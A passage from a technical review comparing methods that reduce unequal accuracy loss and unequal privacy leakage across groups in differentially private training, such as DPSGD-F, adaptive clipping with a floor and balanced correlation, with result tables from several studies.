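| 3 for every digit | 2.3 | 20.1 | 3.9 |
| 5 for every digit | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| A separate bound for each digit | 2.8 | 4.3 | 2.9 |

A higher bound helped both digits, so a bound of 1 was too low for this task. Some of the improvement may come from faster training, because the learning rate stayed the same and a higher bound allows longer steps. Even with a bound of 5, the 8s lost more than seven times as much accuracy as the 2s.

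### A separate bound for each group

The last row of the table shows a method called DPSGD-F. In each round, it does the following:

1. Count how many gradients in each group are longer than a base bound C₀, and how many are not.
2. Add noise to the counts.
3. Use the noisy counts to set a bound for each group k: C_k = C₀ × (1 + share of the group's gradients longer than C₀ / share of all gradients longer than C₀).
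4. Clip each gradient to its group's bound.
5. Add noise in proportion to the largest of these bounds.

Suppose C₀ is 1 and 40% of all gradients are longer than that. A group in which 80% are longer gets a bound of 3, and a group in which 20% are longer gets a bound of 1.5.

The privacy guarantee still holds because the noise is large enough to hide the longest gradient any group can contribute. The counts use some of the privacy budget, but one record changes them by only one, so the method can add a lot of noise to them. In the digit experiment they used about 0.01 of the total ε, which the team offset by running 19 fewer rounds out of roughly 12,800.

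However, the groups no longer have equal protection. Everyone gets noise that matches the largest clipping bound, so the group with that bound gets only the stated ε, while a group whose bound is half as large has an ε about half as large. DPSGD-F therefore equalises accuracy by giving stronger privacy to the groups that lose little from it.

On census data, DPSGD-F reduced the accuracy lost to privacy for both sexes and made the loss more equal between them. The table compares it with a simpler method that weights each record in inverse proportion to its group's size.

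| Dataset | Group | DP-SGD | Weights by group size | DPSGD-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Men | 7.4 | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| | Women | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Dutch | Men | 15.3 | 15.5 | 1.6 |
| | Women | 4.7 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Dutch, fewer women | Men | 8.6 | 14.2 | 2.8 |
| | Women | 24.0 | −2.5 | 4.4 |

Weighting by group size changed nothing on Adult. On the Dutch data with fewer women, it overcorrected: the model classified women more accurately than it did without privacy, while its accuracy for men fell by 14 points. On the digits, weighting equalised the accuracy loss, but each digit lost 15 points.

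Some of the improvement on census data may come from a higher clipping bound overall rather than from treating groups differently. DPSGD-F tends to raise the bound for every group, since a group whose gradients exceed the base bound C₀ as often as average gets a bound of 2C₀. The paper tested higher uniform bounds only on the digits, where they helped a great deal.

The formula can also set a bound far too high. In the invented batch, all the minority's gradients exceed C₀ = 1, compared with 5% of all gradients, so the minority's bound would be 21. Its gradients are only 5 long, but the noise would be 21 times larger and would drown out both groups' gradients. In the digit experiment, the largest bound stayed close to 3.

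Esipova and colleagues got weaker results when they tested DPSGD-F on digits with a different network. Accuracy fell by 24.9 points on the 8s and 8.5 points on the 2s. They also point out that the method requires the group of every person in the training data. Collecting that information may be prohibited, and it creates a new privacy risk because it could be stolen.

### Scaling every gradient by the same factor

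Esipova and colleagues' method, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, does not use group labels. It aims to prevent gradient misalignment, in which clipping turns the update away from some groups. The method multiplies gradients by C/Z, where C is the clipping bound and Z is a second bound that should exceed the length of nearly all gradients. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor leaves the direction of their sum unchanged. Any gradient longer than Z is clipped to length C. An earlier version by another team discarded these longer gradients, which could make the disparity worse because they often come from underrepresented groups.

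After each round, the method counts how many gradients exceed a chosen multiple of Z and adds noise to the count. It raises Z if there are too many and lowers it if there are too few. No record can contribute more than C to the sum, so the usual amount of noise still protects every record. Esipova and colleagues added about ten times as much noise to the count, and the total ε stayed the same to three significant digits.

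With Z = 5 and C = 1, every gradient in the invented batch shrinks to a fifth of its length. The majority's total becomes 15.2 and the minority's becomes 5, and the sum keeps its original direction. With noise of 4, the signal-to-noise ratios are 3.8 and 1.25, the same as with a clipping bound of 5, because global scaling is equivalent to ordinary clipping at Z with a lower learning rate. It keeps the right direction but adds more noise relative to the signal.

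Esipova and colleagues compared the methods on digits at ε = 5.90 and on celebrity faces at ε = 2.49. For the faces, the task was to classify gender, and the groups were people with and without glasses. The table gives the accuracy lost to privacy, in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

| Method | 2s | Rare 8s | Faces without glasses | Faces with glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 8.9 | 57.9 | 9.3 | 15.7 |
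| DPSGD-F | 8.5 | 24.9 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | 6.0 | 18.8 | 1.6 | 5.2 |

Global scaling reduced the accuracy loss for every group in the table, but the 8s still lost three times as much as the 2s. It also did better than DP-SGD on the Adult and Dutch data.

These tests used one fixed group of settings for each dataset. Demelius and colleagues tried many settings on six datasets at ε = 5 and found that global scaling helped less consistently. It significantly narrowed the accuracy gap on Adult and the celebrity faces with settings taken from ordinary training, and on the faces and the digits with settings tuned for private training. It did not significantly change the gap on the law school, COMPAS or employment records with either group of settings. Because it seldom made accuracy or the gap worse, they consider it a reasonable alternative to DP-SGD, though it may not solve the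 problem.

### Stopping the bound from shrinking too far

Some methods adjust the clipping bound during training so that the developer doesn't have to choose one. They count how many gradients exceed the current bound and move it towards a target, such as half of the gradients exceeding it. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues found in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) that this can make the bound collapse and leave the minority with almost no influence.

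Their example is a program that estimates an average by gradient descent, without any noise. The data has 60% of its points at 0 and 40% at 1, so the correct average is 0.4. Each point pulls the estimate towards itself with a force equal to its distance from the estimate. The pulls balance at 0.4, because 60 × 0.4 and 40 × 0.6 are both 24.

Now suppose the method adjusts the bound so that half the gradients exceed it. Only the minority's gradients, 40% of the total, exceed a bound between 0.4 and 0.6, so the method lowers the bound to 0.4. The majority's pull is still 24, but the minority's falls to 16, so the estimate moves towards 0. This shortens the majority's gradients, so the bound shrinks further, and the process repeats until the estimate reaches 0 and the minority's points no longer affect it.

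Zhao and colleagues add a floor below which the bound cannot fall:

new C = max(C_floor, C × exp(η_C × (share above the threshold − target share)))

Here η_C controls how quickly the bound changes. In the example, a floor of 0.6 keeps the estimate at 0.4. A floor of 0.3 would let the estimate drift to 0.2, so a floor that is too low only partly solves the problem.

The floor needs no group labels and does not affect the privacy proof. The method looks at the data twice in each round, once for the gradients and once for the count. Together these have the same privacy cost as a single step with noise

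σ_total = 1 / √(1/σ_gradient² + 1/σ_count²)

With ten times as much noise on the count as on the gradients, σ_total is only 0.5% smaller than σ_gradient, so counting weakens privacy only slightly.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Adult, the Dutch census, celebrity faces, digits with few 8s, and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images. In the two image sets with ten classes, the floor raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 points compared with adaptive clipping without a floor, and by 5 points compared with a fixed, tuned bound. Fashion MNIST has equal numbers of each kind of clothing, but pullovers, coats and shirts are easy to confuse, so the floor seems to help hard classes as well as rare ones. Differences on the census data were smaller. On the Dutch data, accuracy was slightly better for men and about the same for women.

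The collapse does not prove that global scaling fails in the form Esipova and colleagues used. Zhao and colleagues are mathematically correct to treat global scaling as a kind of adaptive clipping without a floor, but their version aimed to have half the gradients exceed 2.5 times the bound. Esipova and colleagues intended Z to exceed the length of nearly all the gradients, and that higher target makes the bound less prone to collapse.

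The floor is another setting to tune, and tuning it on private data uses some of the privacy budget. When Zhao and colleagues accounted for this, the floor still improved accuracy on the worst kind of clothing at moderate and high ε, but less consistently at low ε. A fixed floor of 0.1 worked almost as well as a tuned one, so developers may not need to tune it. On Fashion MNIST, accuracy on the worst class sometimes fell as ε rose and noise decreased, apparently because training concentrated more on the easier classes.

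### Smoother clipping

Ordinary clipping shortens every gradient above the bound to exactly the same length. Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *SoftAdaClip*, replace it with a smooth curve, using the hyperbolic tangent function:

new gradient = tanh(C/‖g‖) × g

The method also adjusts the clipping threshold C during training. Because tanh(x) is less than x for positive x, no gradient can end up longer than C, so the usual amount of noise is enough.

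The formula is meant to preserve some of the difference between long gradients, but it preserves very little. With C = 1, gradients of length 1.1 and 1.2 shrink to 0.79 and 0.82, while gradients of length 5 and 20 shrink to 0.987 and 0.999. Shorter gradients shrink more than under ordinary clipping, and one of length 0.8 becomes 0.68. In the invented batch, the minority's share of the update would grow slightly, but only because the majority's gradients shrink.

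Soleymani and colleagues tested SoftAdaClip at ε = 8 on two sets of intensive care records, MIMIC-III and eICU, and on the Adult dataset. They compared the groups' losses instead of their accuracy. SoftAdaClip had the smallest difference in loss between groups in seven of nine comparisons with DP-SGD and adaptive clipping. Its overall accuracy was never more than one percentage point below that of adaptive clipping.

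A smaller difference in loss does not necessarily mean the model treats the groups more equally. On eICU, where the task was to predict death, the difference in loss between younger and older patients roughly halved, from 10.5 to 5.3. But the loss for all patients also roughly halved, from 48.1 to 25.2, so the difference stayed at just over a fifth of the overall loss. Accuracy hardly changed, at 78.4% with DP-SGD and 77.9% with SoftAdaClip. A model's loss can fall without the model classifying more patients correctly, for example if it becomes less confident when it is wrong. Soleymani and colleagues do not report accuracy by group, so their results do not show whether the accuracy gap changed.

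The largest reported improvement, an 87% smaller difference in loss between groups on Adult, comes from comparing SoftAdaClip with a DP-SGD model that had barely learned the task. That model was 62.8% accurate, against 84.5% for SoftAdaClip. The improvement over adaptive clipping with the same starting bound (0.01) was 16.5%. With a starting bound of 0.1, the difference was about 10% larger under SoftAdaClip than under DP-SGD or adaptive clipping. Soleymani and colleagues suggest that this model's gradients were already small, so the smooth curve removed useful information from them.

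Smoothing was not enough without an adaptive bound. With the bound C fixed, the smooth version had a smaller difference in loss than DP-SGD in six comparisons and a larger one in seven.

### Using records from small groups more often

A developer can also give a small group more influence by including its records in more batches. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, call their version DP-IS-SGD, for importance sampling. If ordinary DP-SGD includes each record in a batch with probability p, the new method uses

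p / (number of groups × the group's share of the data)

If examples are sampled so that each group supplies the same number to a batch on average, clipping and noise work as usual, but the developer has to calculate the privacy guarantee as if every record had the highest sampling probability in the dataset. In a dataset with two groups, records from a group with 5% of the data are sampled ten times as often as under uniform sampling. With plenty of noise, privacy depends mainly on the ratio of this probability to the noise, so keeping the same ε requires about ten times as much noise.

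Oversampling often fails in ordinary training because a large network can fit all its training data without it. Kulynych and colleagues show this with celebrity faces, which they split into four groups by sex and hair colour. Blond men were the smallest group, with 1,387 of about 163,000 training images.

| Training method | Blond men, training accuracy | Blond men, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 42% |
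| Ordinary with importance sampling | 100% | 38% |
| DP-SGD | 41% | 29% |
| DP-SGD with importance sampling | 96% | 85% |

Differential privacy limits how much a model's behaviour on training data can differ from its behaviour on new data. Apart from a small term for δ, the limit is (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), the same as for membership attacks. It holds on average for groups of any size. An improvement for a group on the training data is therefore more likely to carry over to new people.

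In the same experiment, test accuracy rose from 74% to 92% for blond women but fell for the majority groups, from 98% to 91% for other women and from 100% to 92% for other men. For ε between 2 and 12, importance sampling reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups by 40 to 60 points and lowered overall accuracy by about 8 points.

Importance sampling worked less well on other photographs. On the UTKFace photographs, the difference between groups was similar with and without it, probably because the largest group was only about seven times the size of the smallest. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, the difference shrank but overall accuracy fell sharply. The rarest of its 13 groups had 309 of the 550,000 training images, so the method would include each of them about 137 times as often as before, which severely weakens the privacy guarantee.

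Kulynych and colleagues could not get good overall accuracy from DPSGD-F on any of these three photo datasets, so they compared the two methods on the Adult dataset, at ε of about 0.7. They divided people into four groups by sex and income.

| Method | Difference between best and worst groups | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0 points | 83.6% |
| DP-SGD | 85.2 points | 80.2% |
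| DPSGD-F | 65.7 points | 83.2% |
| DP-IS-SGD | 24.6 points | 76.6% |

DPSGD-F is designed to make each group lose the same amount of accuracy to privacy, and here it restored almost exactly the accuracy gap that the ordinary model had. Importance sampling is designed to make accuracy itself equal, so it can reduce a gap that the ordinary model already had. Because these groups are partly defined by income, much of the improvement may come from classifying high earners more accurately and low earners less accurately. The table does not show how the gap between men and women changed.

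### When people choose their own privacy budgets

All these repairs assume that everyone has the same ε. Some newer systems let each person choose their own, and people with a stigmatised disease, for example, may want stronger protection than others. The system provides it by using their records less often or by clipping their gradients to a smaller maximum size. The model then learns less about their disease, even if they make up half the data, and makes worse predictions for future patients who have it.

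*INO-SGD* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by reducing the influence of the examples that the model already handles best. In each batch, the method sorts examples by loss and gives less weight to those with the lowest loss. The weights decline gradually, in a way that keeps the total effect of adding a person's record within that person's own limit. Dropping the low-loss examples entirely would break the privacy guarantee, because adding one person could change which other people's records the method drops.

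In tests on image classes, accuracy rose by about 10 points for people with stricter privacy budgets, and overall accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. On two of the datasets, accuracy fell moderately for some people with looser budgets. Fixes such as DPSGD-F do not suit this case because they do not respect the privacy budget each person chose.

### How the repairs compare

| Repair | Needs group labels? | Effect on overall accuracy | Tested on |
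|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clipping bounds (DPSGD-F) | Yes | Better than DP-SGD on digits, Adult and Dutch data; poor in one team's tests on photographs | Digits, faces, wildlife, Adult, Dutch |
| Global scaling (DPSGD-Global-Adapt) | No | Usually the same as DP-SGD or better | Digits, faces, Adult, Dutch, law school, COMPAS, employment |
| Adaptive clipping with a floor | No | Usually about the same as a tuned fixed bound or better | Digits, clothing, faces, Adult, Dutch |
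| Smooth adaptive clipping (SoftAdaClip) | No | At most 1 point below adaptive clipping | MIMIC-III, eICU, Adult |
| Importance sampling (DP-IS-SGD) | Yes | About 8 points lower on celebrity faces, 3.6 lower on Adult | Faces, wildlife, Adult |
| Reducing the weight of easy examples (INO-SGD) | No, but needs each person's budget | The same or slightly better than the existing method for individual budgets | Digits and small colour photographs |

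The table does not rank the methods, because few of them were tested in the same way. Soleymani and colleagues compare SoftAdaClip with published results for global scaling on the Adult dataset. The difference in loss between men and women was smaller with SoftAdaClip (0.168 against 0.21), but the loss itself was higher for both men (0.532 against 0.39) and women (0.364 against 0.18). The privacy budgets also differed, with ε at 8 for SoftAdaClip and 3.41 for global scaling. Soleymani and colleagues recommend a more direct comparison.

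## Can the gap in leakage be closed?

Several methods narrow the leakage gap, but few come close to eliminating it. In one test on census records, Kabir and colleagues resampled the training data and cut the gap in attribute inference between women and men from 12.5 points to 2.1. For membership inference, a variant of DP-SGD narrowed the gap by roughly a sixth to two fifths, and choosing a smaller ε often did about as well. Fairness constraints, which aim to equalise a model's errors, sometimes made the most exposed groups easier to attack.

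A narrower gap is not always an improvement. If an attack is correct for 64% of group A and 58% of group B, lowering A's figure to 58% closes the gap and benefits group A. Raising B's figure to 64% also closes the gap but benefits nobody. The gap also closes when a model learns too little to leak anything.

### Clipping the most influential groups harder

Yang and colleagues found that the groups contributing most to a model's updates tended to leak the most. They took the idea from privacy auditors, who plant mislabelled records in the training data and test whether an attack can detect them. Such records produce large gradients, so the model is more likely to memorise them. Their method, DP-SGD-S, clips the most influential groups harder. In each round, it does the following:

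1. Shorten every gradient longer than 1 to a length of 1.
2. Average the shortened gradients over the whole batch and within each group, adding noise to each total.
3. Set a bound for each group k: C_k = C × min(τ, length of the batch average / length of group k's average).
4. Clip each original gradient to its group's bound.
5. Add noise in proportion to the largest of these bounds.

Suppose the batch average has a length of 0.4. A group whose average has a length of 0.8 gets half the usual bound. A group whose average has a length of 0.1 would get four times the usual bound, but the cap τ, normally 2, limits it to twice. As in DPSGD-F, the noise matches the largest bound, so groups with smaller bounds get stronger protection than the stated ε.

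The table shows the leakage gap in percentage points of attacker's advantage, with the model's accuracy in brackets. Yang and colleagues measured leakage with their per-record audit.

| Data and groups | DP-SGD, ε = 10 | DP-SGD-S, ε = 10 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 | DP-SGD-S, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.54 (94.5%) | 2.92 (92.6%) | 1.83 (89.1%) | 1.55 (88.6%) |
| Adult, by gender | 0.27 (84.9%) | 0.16 (84.9%) | 0.20 (84.8%) | 0.11 (84.6%) |
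| Law school records, by race | 0.59 (89.7%) | 0.43 (89.6%) | 0.39 (89.6%) | 0.21 (89.6%) |
| UTKFace, by ethnicity | 1.19 (86.8%) | 0.74 (84.6%) | 0.24 (81.6%) | 0.27 (81.4%) |

DP-SGD-S narrowed the gap everywhere except on the face photographs at ε = 1, mainly by protecting the exposed groups. In 15 of 16 experiments, no group leaked more than it had under DP-SGD.

A developer could often get a similar result by lowering ε. On the law school records, DP-SGD at ε = 1 had a slightly smaller gap than DP-SGD-S at ε = 10, with the same accuracy and a much stronger privacy guarantee. On the digits, a straight line between the two DP-SGD results gives a gap of about 2.9 points at 92.6% accuracy, which is what DP-SGD-S achieved. On the faces, the line gives 0.78 points, and the actual gap was 0.74. The line is only a rough guide, partly because Yang and colleagues trained the image models differently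 at the two values of ε. DP-SGD-S helped most clearly at ε = 1 on the Adult and law school records, where it nearly halved gaps that were already tiny and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

The noise in step 2 may explain why the method helped less with images. The digit network has roughly 25,000 parameters, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 per parameter has a length of about 160. A batch of 256 has about 26 images of each digit, so the shortened gradients for one digit add up to a length of at most 26. The bounds may therefore depend more on noise than on what each group contributed. A logistic regression on census records has far fewer parameters, so the noise obscures less of each group's contribution.

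### Can one repair equalise both accuracy and leakage?

DP-SGD-S does the opposite of DPSGD-F, which raises the clipping bound for groups with many long gradients so that the model can learn more from them. In the invented batch of 95 majority and 5 minority examples, DP-SGD-S would set bounds of about 0.95 for the majority and 0.76 for the minority if the noise in step 2 were negligible. The minority's signal-to-noise ratio would fall from 1.25 to 1, and the majority's would rise from 19 to 20.

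DP-SGD-S also left existing accuracy gaps in place. On the law school records, the accuracy gap between racial groups was 15.0 points with ordinary training and 15.6 with DP-SGD-S at ε = 10.

The two aims conflict when a model can learn about a group only by letting a few records change it a lot, because those changes also expose the records. They conflict less when the leakage comes from overfitting that doesn't improve accuracy. The weight penalty that Zhong and colleagues tested on high earners in the Adult data nearly closed the leakage gap and made the model more accurate.

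A better-suited model can also help with both aims. Yang and colleagues trained three models on the digits in the ordinary way and measured leakage gaps of 11.1 points for logistic regression, 14.2 for a simple neural network and 4.9 for a convolutional network, a type designed for images. The convolutional network was also the most accurate. Its advantage over the other two was larger than any gain from DP-SGD-S.

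More data from the exposed group should also narrow the gap. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* includes a simplified calculation in which a training record's effect on the model's score for that record is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of training records from the same group. Doubling n would halve the effect that a membership attack tries to detect. The calculation assumes that each group mostly shapes its own part of the model, which is more plausible for groups with very different features. Artificial records may help less than real ones, since they can be near-copies of records already in the training data.

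### Evening out the correlations

Attribute inference needs a different repair, because it exploits a pattern in the data. Plain mutual information regularisation, which penalises what predictions reveal about the hidden attribute, narrowed the gap only when it was strong enough to damage the model. Kabir and colleagues tried applying the penalty to the more exposed group alone. Training then minimises

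prediction error for everyone + β × I(hidden attribute; prediction) within the exposed group

where β sets the strength of the penalty. They call this disparity-aware regularisation. Against an attack that uses confidence scores, it narrowed the gap somewhat before accuracy fell much. Against an attack that uses only predicted labels, it could not narrow the gap without a large loss of accuracy. A likely reason is that a label-only attack ignores small changes in confidence, so the penalty has to change the predictions themselves.

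Their second defence, balanced correlation, changes the training data instead. The developer measures the correlation between the hidden attribute and the label in each group, finds the group with the weakest correlation, and removes records from the other groups until their correlations are equally weak.

Suppose the correlation between being married and having a high income is 0.4 for men and 0.1 for women. The table shows how the developer would resample 1,000 men.

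| Men | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Married, high income | 350 | 183 |
| Married, low income | 150 | 150 |
| Single, high income | 150 | 150 |
| Single, low income | 350 | 183 |
| Correlation | 0.4 | 0.1 |

About two thirds of the men remain. If both attributes start and stay evenly split, the share of any group that remains is (1 − |r|) / (1 − |r_min|), where r is the group's correlation and r_min is the weakest correlation among the groups. Kabir and colleagues also kept two thirds of their training data when they balanced men and women.

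The next table gives the gap in attack accuracy between the most and least exposed groups, in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is for the attack on confidence scores and the second is for the label-only attack. The fairness constraint in the last column is equalised odds.

| Groups | No defence | Balanced correlation | Fairness constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, men and women | 12.5, 15.0 | 2.1, 3.6 | 11.5, 11.9 |
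| Census, 51 states | 22.9, 26.8 | 10.9, 7.6 | not tested |
| Hospital, ten groups by patient status | 17.3, 20.5 | 7.3, 4.3 | not tested |

Balancing the correlations hardly changed the census model's accuracy, which rose from 73.2% to 73.9% for men and fell from 78.2% to 77.9% for women. It also lowered the accuracy of the attack on confidence scores in the most exposed state, from 73.8% to 62.9%.

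The gap between states narrowed but did not close, and some of the remaining gap may be due to chance. If each state had 750 records and the attack were equally accurate in every state, random variation would still typically produce a difference of about 8 points between the highest and lowest of 51 states.

The improvement may also look larger than it is because the developer removed only men whose marital status could be guessed correctly from their income. The guess that men with high incomes are married and men with low incomes are single is right for 70% of the original 1,000 men in the example, but for only 55% of those who remain. Leaving easily guessed people out of the training data lowers the attack's accuracy on the people still in it, but an attacker who knows the pattern from census data can still guess about everyone without using the model.

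Kabir and colleagues chose the correlations in their datasets, and real groups may differ in other ways that balancing would not fix. Their accuracy result is also harder to interpret because they drew the test records at random, without adjusting the correlations. Balancing offers no formal guarantee, and it requires the developer to know everyone's group and hidden attribute. A smaller training set can also increase overfitting, and therefore exposure to membership inference.

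Balancing one set of groups could in principle leave another more exposed, but Kabir and colleagues think this is unlikely. They argue that if nurses are the most exposed occupation and most nurses are women, weakening the correlation among nurses should also protect women. This is plausible when one group's exposure drives the other's, but it may not hold for every overlap between groups.

For link inference, Zhong, Yu and colleagues designed a defence that also addresses a cause of the gap. Connections in sparse groups tended to be more exposed, so their method randomly changes connections during training to bring the groups' densities closer together. They found that it narrowed the gap more than existing defences did, and balanced protection and accuracy better. As with the other link defences, it is unclear how much of the narrowing came from protecting the exposed groups.

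### Why a fairness constraint can increase leakage

In the table above, equalised odds narrowed the gap in attribute inference between men and women by only 1.1 to 3.1 points, and lowered the model's accuracy for women from 78.2% to 70.3%. The constraint equalises error rates, but the attack exploits the correlation between the hidden attribute and the label, and that correlation may remain even when error rates are equal. Dibbo and colleagues found that fairness constraints in some cases made groups more exposed to attribute inference.

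The results for membership inference are more worrying. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained neural networks on artificial data with two groups and two outcomes. The smallest of the four subgroups had about 25 training records, and the ordinary model classified it badly. They compared it with the subgroup that had the same outcome but belonged to the larger group. They then enforced equalised odds in two ways, by constraining the model during training and by post-processing, which adjusts the predictions of a finished model.

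| Method | Smallest subgroup, training accuracy | Smallest subgroup, test accuracy | Smallest subgroup, attack accuracy | Comparison subgroup, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.2% | 39.1% | 63.9% | 84.7% |
| Constraint during training | 80.1% | 49.2% | 68.8% | 79.2% |
| Post-processing | 48.4% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 47.9% |

The constraint raised the model's accuracy on the smallest subgroup by 28 points for training records but by only 10 for new ones. The model had met the constraint largely by memorising the subgroup's training records. In a similar experiment, the attack's accuracy on one person's record rose from 63% to 93%.

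Post-processing reduced leakage, but it equalised the error rates mainly by lowering the comparison subgroup's accuracy by 37 points. Leakage fell for the smallest subgroup, but its accuracy rose by only 2 points.

These figures also help to explain why fairness constraints can narrow the leakage gap only for limited classes of attackers, as Kulynych and colleagues proved. Yeom and colleagues analysed one such simple attacker, whose advantage is the model's training accuracy minus its test accuracy. If a model had the same training accuracy for two groups, and the same test accuracy, this attacker would do equally well against each group. An attacker who also sees confidence scores might still do better against one group.

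Even the simple attacker benefits when the constraint holds only on the training data. In Chang and Shokri's experiment, the constrained model was about 80% accurate on the training records of both the smallest and the comparison subgroup, but 49% and 79% accurate on new records. These accuracies would give the simple attacker an advantage of about 31 points for the smallest subgroup and 1 point for the other, compared with 13 points and 1 point without the constraint. Equalising training accuracy would more than double the leakage gap for this attacker.

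### Results on real records

Chang and Shokri repeated the test with decision trees on three real datasets: a bank's marketing records, COMPAS and law school records. They divided each dataset into four subgroups, each combining a demographic group with an outcome. The table gives attack accuracy for the least and most exposed subgroups in each dataset.

| Data and groups | Ordinary training | With constraint | Leakage gap |
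|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, by age | 51.6% to 64.5% | 52.1% to 70.7% | 12.9 → 18.6 points |
| COMPAS, by race | 56.5% to 61.1% | 58.9% to 64.8% | 4.6 → 5.9 points |
| COMPAS, by gender | 56.9% to 64.3% | 57.2% to 64.3% | 7.4 → 7.1 points |
| Law school, by race | 51.0% to 72.6% | 51.5% to 81.8% | 21.6 → 30.3 points |
| Law school, by gender | 51.4% to 72.4% | 51.9% to 78.8% | 21.0 → 26.9 points |

The gap widened in four of the five comparisons, and attack accuracy rose for 18 of the 20 subgroups. The gap narrowed only for COMPAS by gender, but this did not help the most exposed people. Their exposure stayed at 64.3%, while the lowest figure in the table rose slightly.

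The most exposed subgroup is not always a demographic minority. In the law school records, attack accuracy rose most for white students with the unfavourable outcome, who made up less than 3% of the data. It rose from 71.1% to 81.8%, but the model's accuracy on new students like them rose only from 10.8% to 11.8%.

The method used to enforce the constraint may have caused some of this. It trains a series of models and picks one at random for each prediction, while the ordinary model is a single tree. On COMPAS by race, the single tree's error rates on training data already differed by less than 10 points, so a constraint that allowed a 10-point difference should have changed little. But training accuracy rose from 72.4% to 79.4%. Switching from one tree to several seems to have made the model fit its training data more closely.

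Comparing the constrained models with one another avoids this problem. When Chang and Shokri tightened the limit on the difference in error rates from 10 points to 0.1, attack accuracy rose from 77.7% to 81.8% for white law students with the unfavourable outcome and stayed at about 74% for non-white students with that outcome. The constraint itself can increase leakage, but by less than the comparison with a single tree suggests.

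The size of the tree mattered more than the constraint. Attacks on a constrained tree with a maximum depth of five questions were 58.3% accurate for white students with the unfavourable outcome, compared with 71.1% for an unconstrained tree of depth ten. But the smaller tree met the constraint partly by becoming less accurate. Its accuracy on new non-white students with the unfavourable outcome fell from 33.4% to 13.3%.

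### Fairness methods that reduced leakage

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, found that fairness training reduced leakage in neural networks. They trained a network to detect smiles in photographs of celebrities, using nine images from majority groups for each one from a minority. Fair mixup, a fairness method that trains on blends of examples, raised the model's accuracy from 87.6% to 90.5% and reduced the gap in error rates between women and men from 21.7 to 5.6. It also reduced the accuracy of a membership attack from 59.8% to 53.2%.

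The two studies may have reached different results because their methods achieve fairness in different ways. Chang and Shokri's constraint made the model fit a few difficult training records more closely, whereas fair mixup made the model less confident about most of its training data, much as regularisation does.

But the attack results are averages over everyone, and 90% of the training images came from majority groups. Fair mixup lowered the model's confidence mainly for these groups and tended to raise it for minorities. For example, if attack accuracy had fallen to 51.3% for the majority and risen to 70% for the minority, the average would still have been 53.2%. The experiment shows that fairness training can reduce average leakage, but we can't tell from it whether the leakage gap narrowed.

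Tian and colleagues also tested attacks that guess a person's gender. An attacker who saw only the smile predictions was right 56.5% of the time before fair mixup and 47.5% afterwards, which is about the level of chance. An attacker who could inspect the network's internal features was right 83.4% of the time before and 82.9% afterwards.

Replacing a biased model with a fairer one may create a new weakness. An attacker who saved the old model's answers can compare them with the new ones. Tian and colleagues found that the change in answers differs between training records and other records, and that attacks using both models separated the two kinds of record better than attacks using the biased model alone. A company that corrects a public model in response to complaints could give attackers this opportunity.

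### Five fairness methods, with and without differential privacy

In July 2026, *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* compared five common fairness methods on six real datasets and an artificial one. Three of the methods change the training data by reweighting it, adding artificial records, or altering features that reveal a person's group. The fourth is the constraint Chang and Shokri used, and the fifth adjusts the finished model's predictions. The researchers measured leakage separately for each combination of group and outcome.

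No method reduced leakage consistently. The constraint reduced it most in random forests, which combine many decision trees, but did poorly in single trees and neural networks. Reweighting reduced it slightly in the simpler models. Adjusting the predictions brought attack accuracy close to 50%, but it changed the model's accuracy for individual subgroups unpredictably, sometimes at the majority's expense. Overall accuracy usually stayed within 3 points of the original, while accuracy for some subgroups changed by as much as 33 points. The smallest subgroups generally remained the most exposed, whichever method the researchers used.

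Adding differential privacy reduced leakage much more reliably. In random forests trained on the bank, COMPAS and medical survey data, it brought attack accuracy to within two percentage points of random guessing for almost every subgroup, with or without a fairness method. But the models often became very inaccurate for people with the less common outcome. In one test on the bank data, accuracy on customers with the rarer, favourable outcome fell by 55 points for those under 25 and by 43 points for older customers, to below 5% in both groups. Accuracy on the other customers rose. The private model predicted the common outcome for nearly everyone, so its smaller leakage gap is weak evidence that a useful model could protect both groups equally.

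Fairness methods did not reliably prevent this. The private forest's accuracy on the same bank customers still fell by 43 to 55 points with reweighting or the constraint. Reweighting worked better with a neural network trained by DP-SGD at ε = 8, where private training lowered accuracy on customers with the favourable outcome by only 1 to 2 points, compared with 44 to 49 points without reweighting. On the artificial data, however, combining reweighting with DP-SGD reduced accuracy on people with the unfavourable outcome to almost zero.

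At moderate values of ε, a model can become less accurate for a group and still leave that group exposed to attack. The researchers divided the COMPAS data by race and outcome and trained private random forests at ε = 5, without a fairness method and with each of four. In all five versions, the model's accuracy on the smallest subgroup fell by 28 to 45 points, yet attack accuracy for that subgroup stayed outside the two-point range around guessing.

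## Can a model be private, accurate and equal across groups at once?

A model can be private, accurate and nearly equal across groups if every group has enough records, but no private method can guarantee this for every possible population. Strict privacy makes it especially hard to serve people in very rare subgroups.

### A guarantee that no private method can give

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) concluded in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* that a classifier sometimes cannot satisfy both pure differential privacy (δ = 0) and exact equalised odds, even if the algorithm knows the whole population instead of a sample. Later papers describe the result more strongly, saying that any algorithm that meets both conditions is no more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer.

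Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in the proof. The example meant to make a classifier unfair leaves it with a true positive rate of 100% in both groups. Agarwal then proved a stronger version that also covers approximate fairness. This proof has two steps, shown here for a lender.

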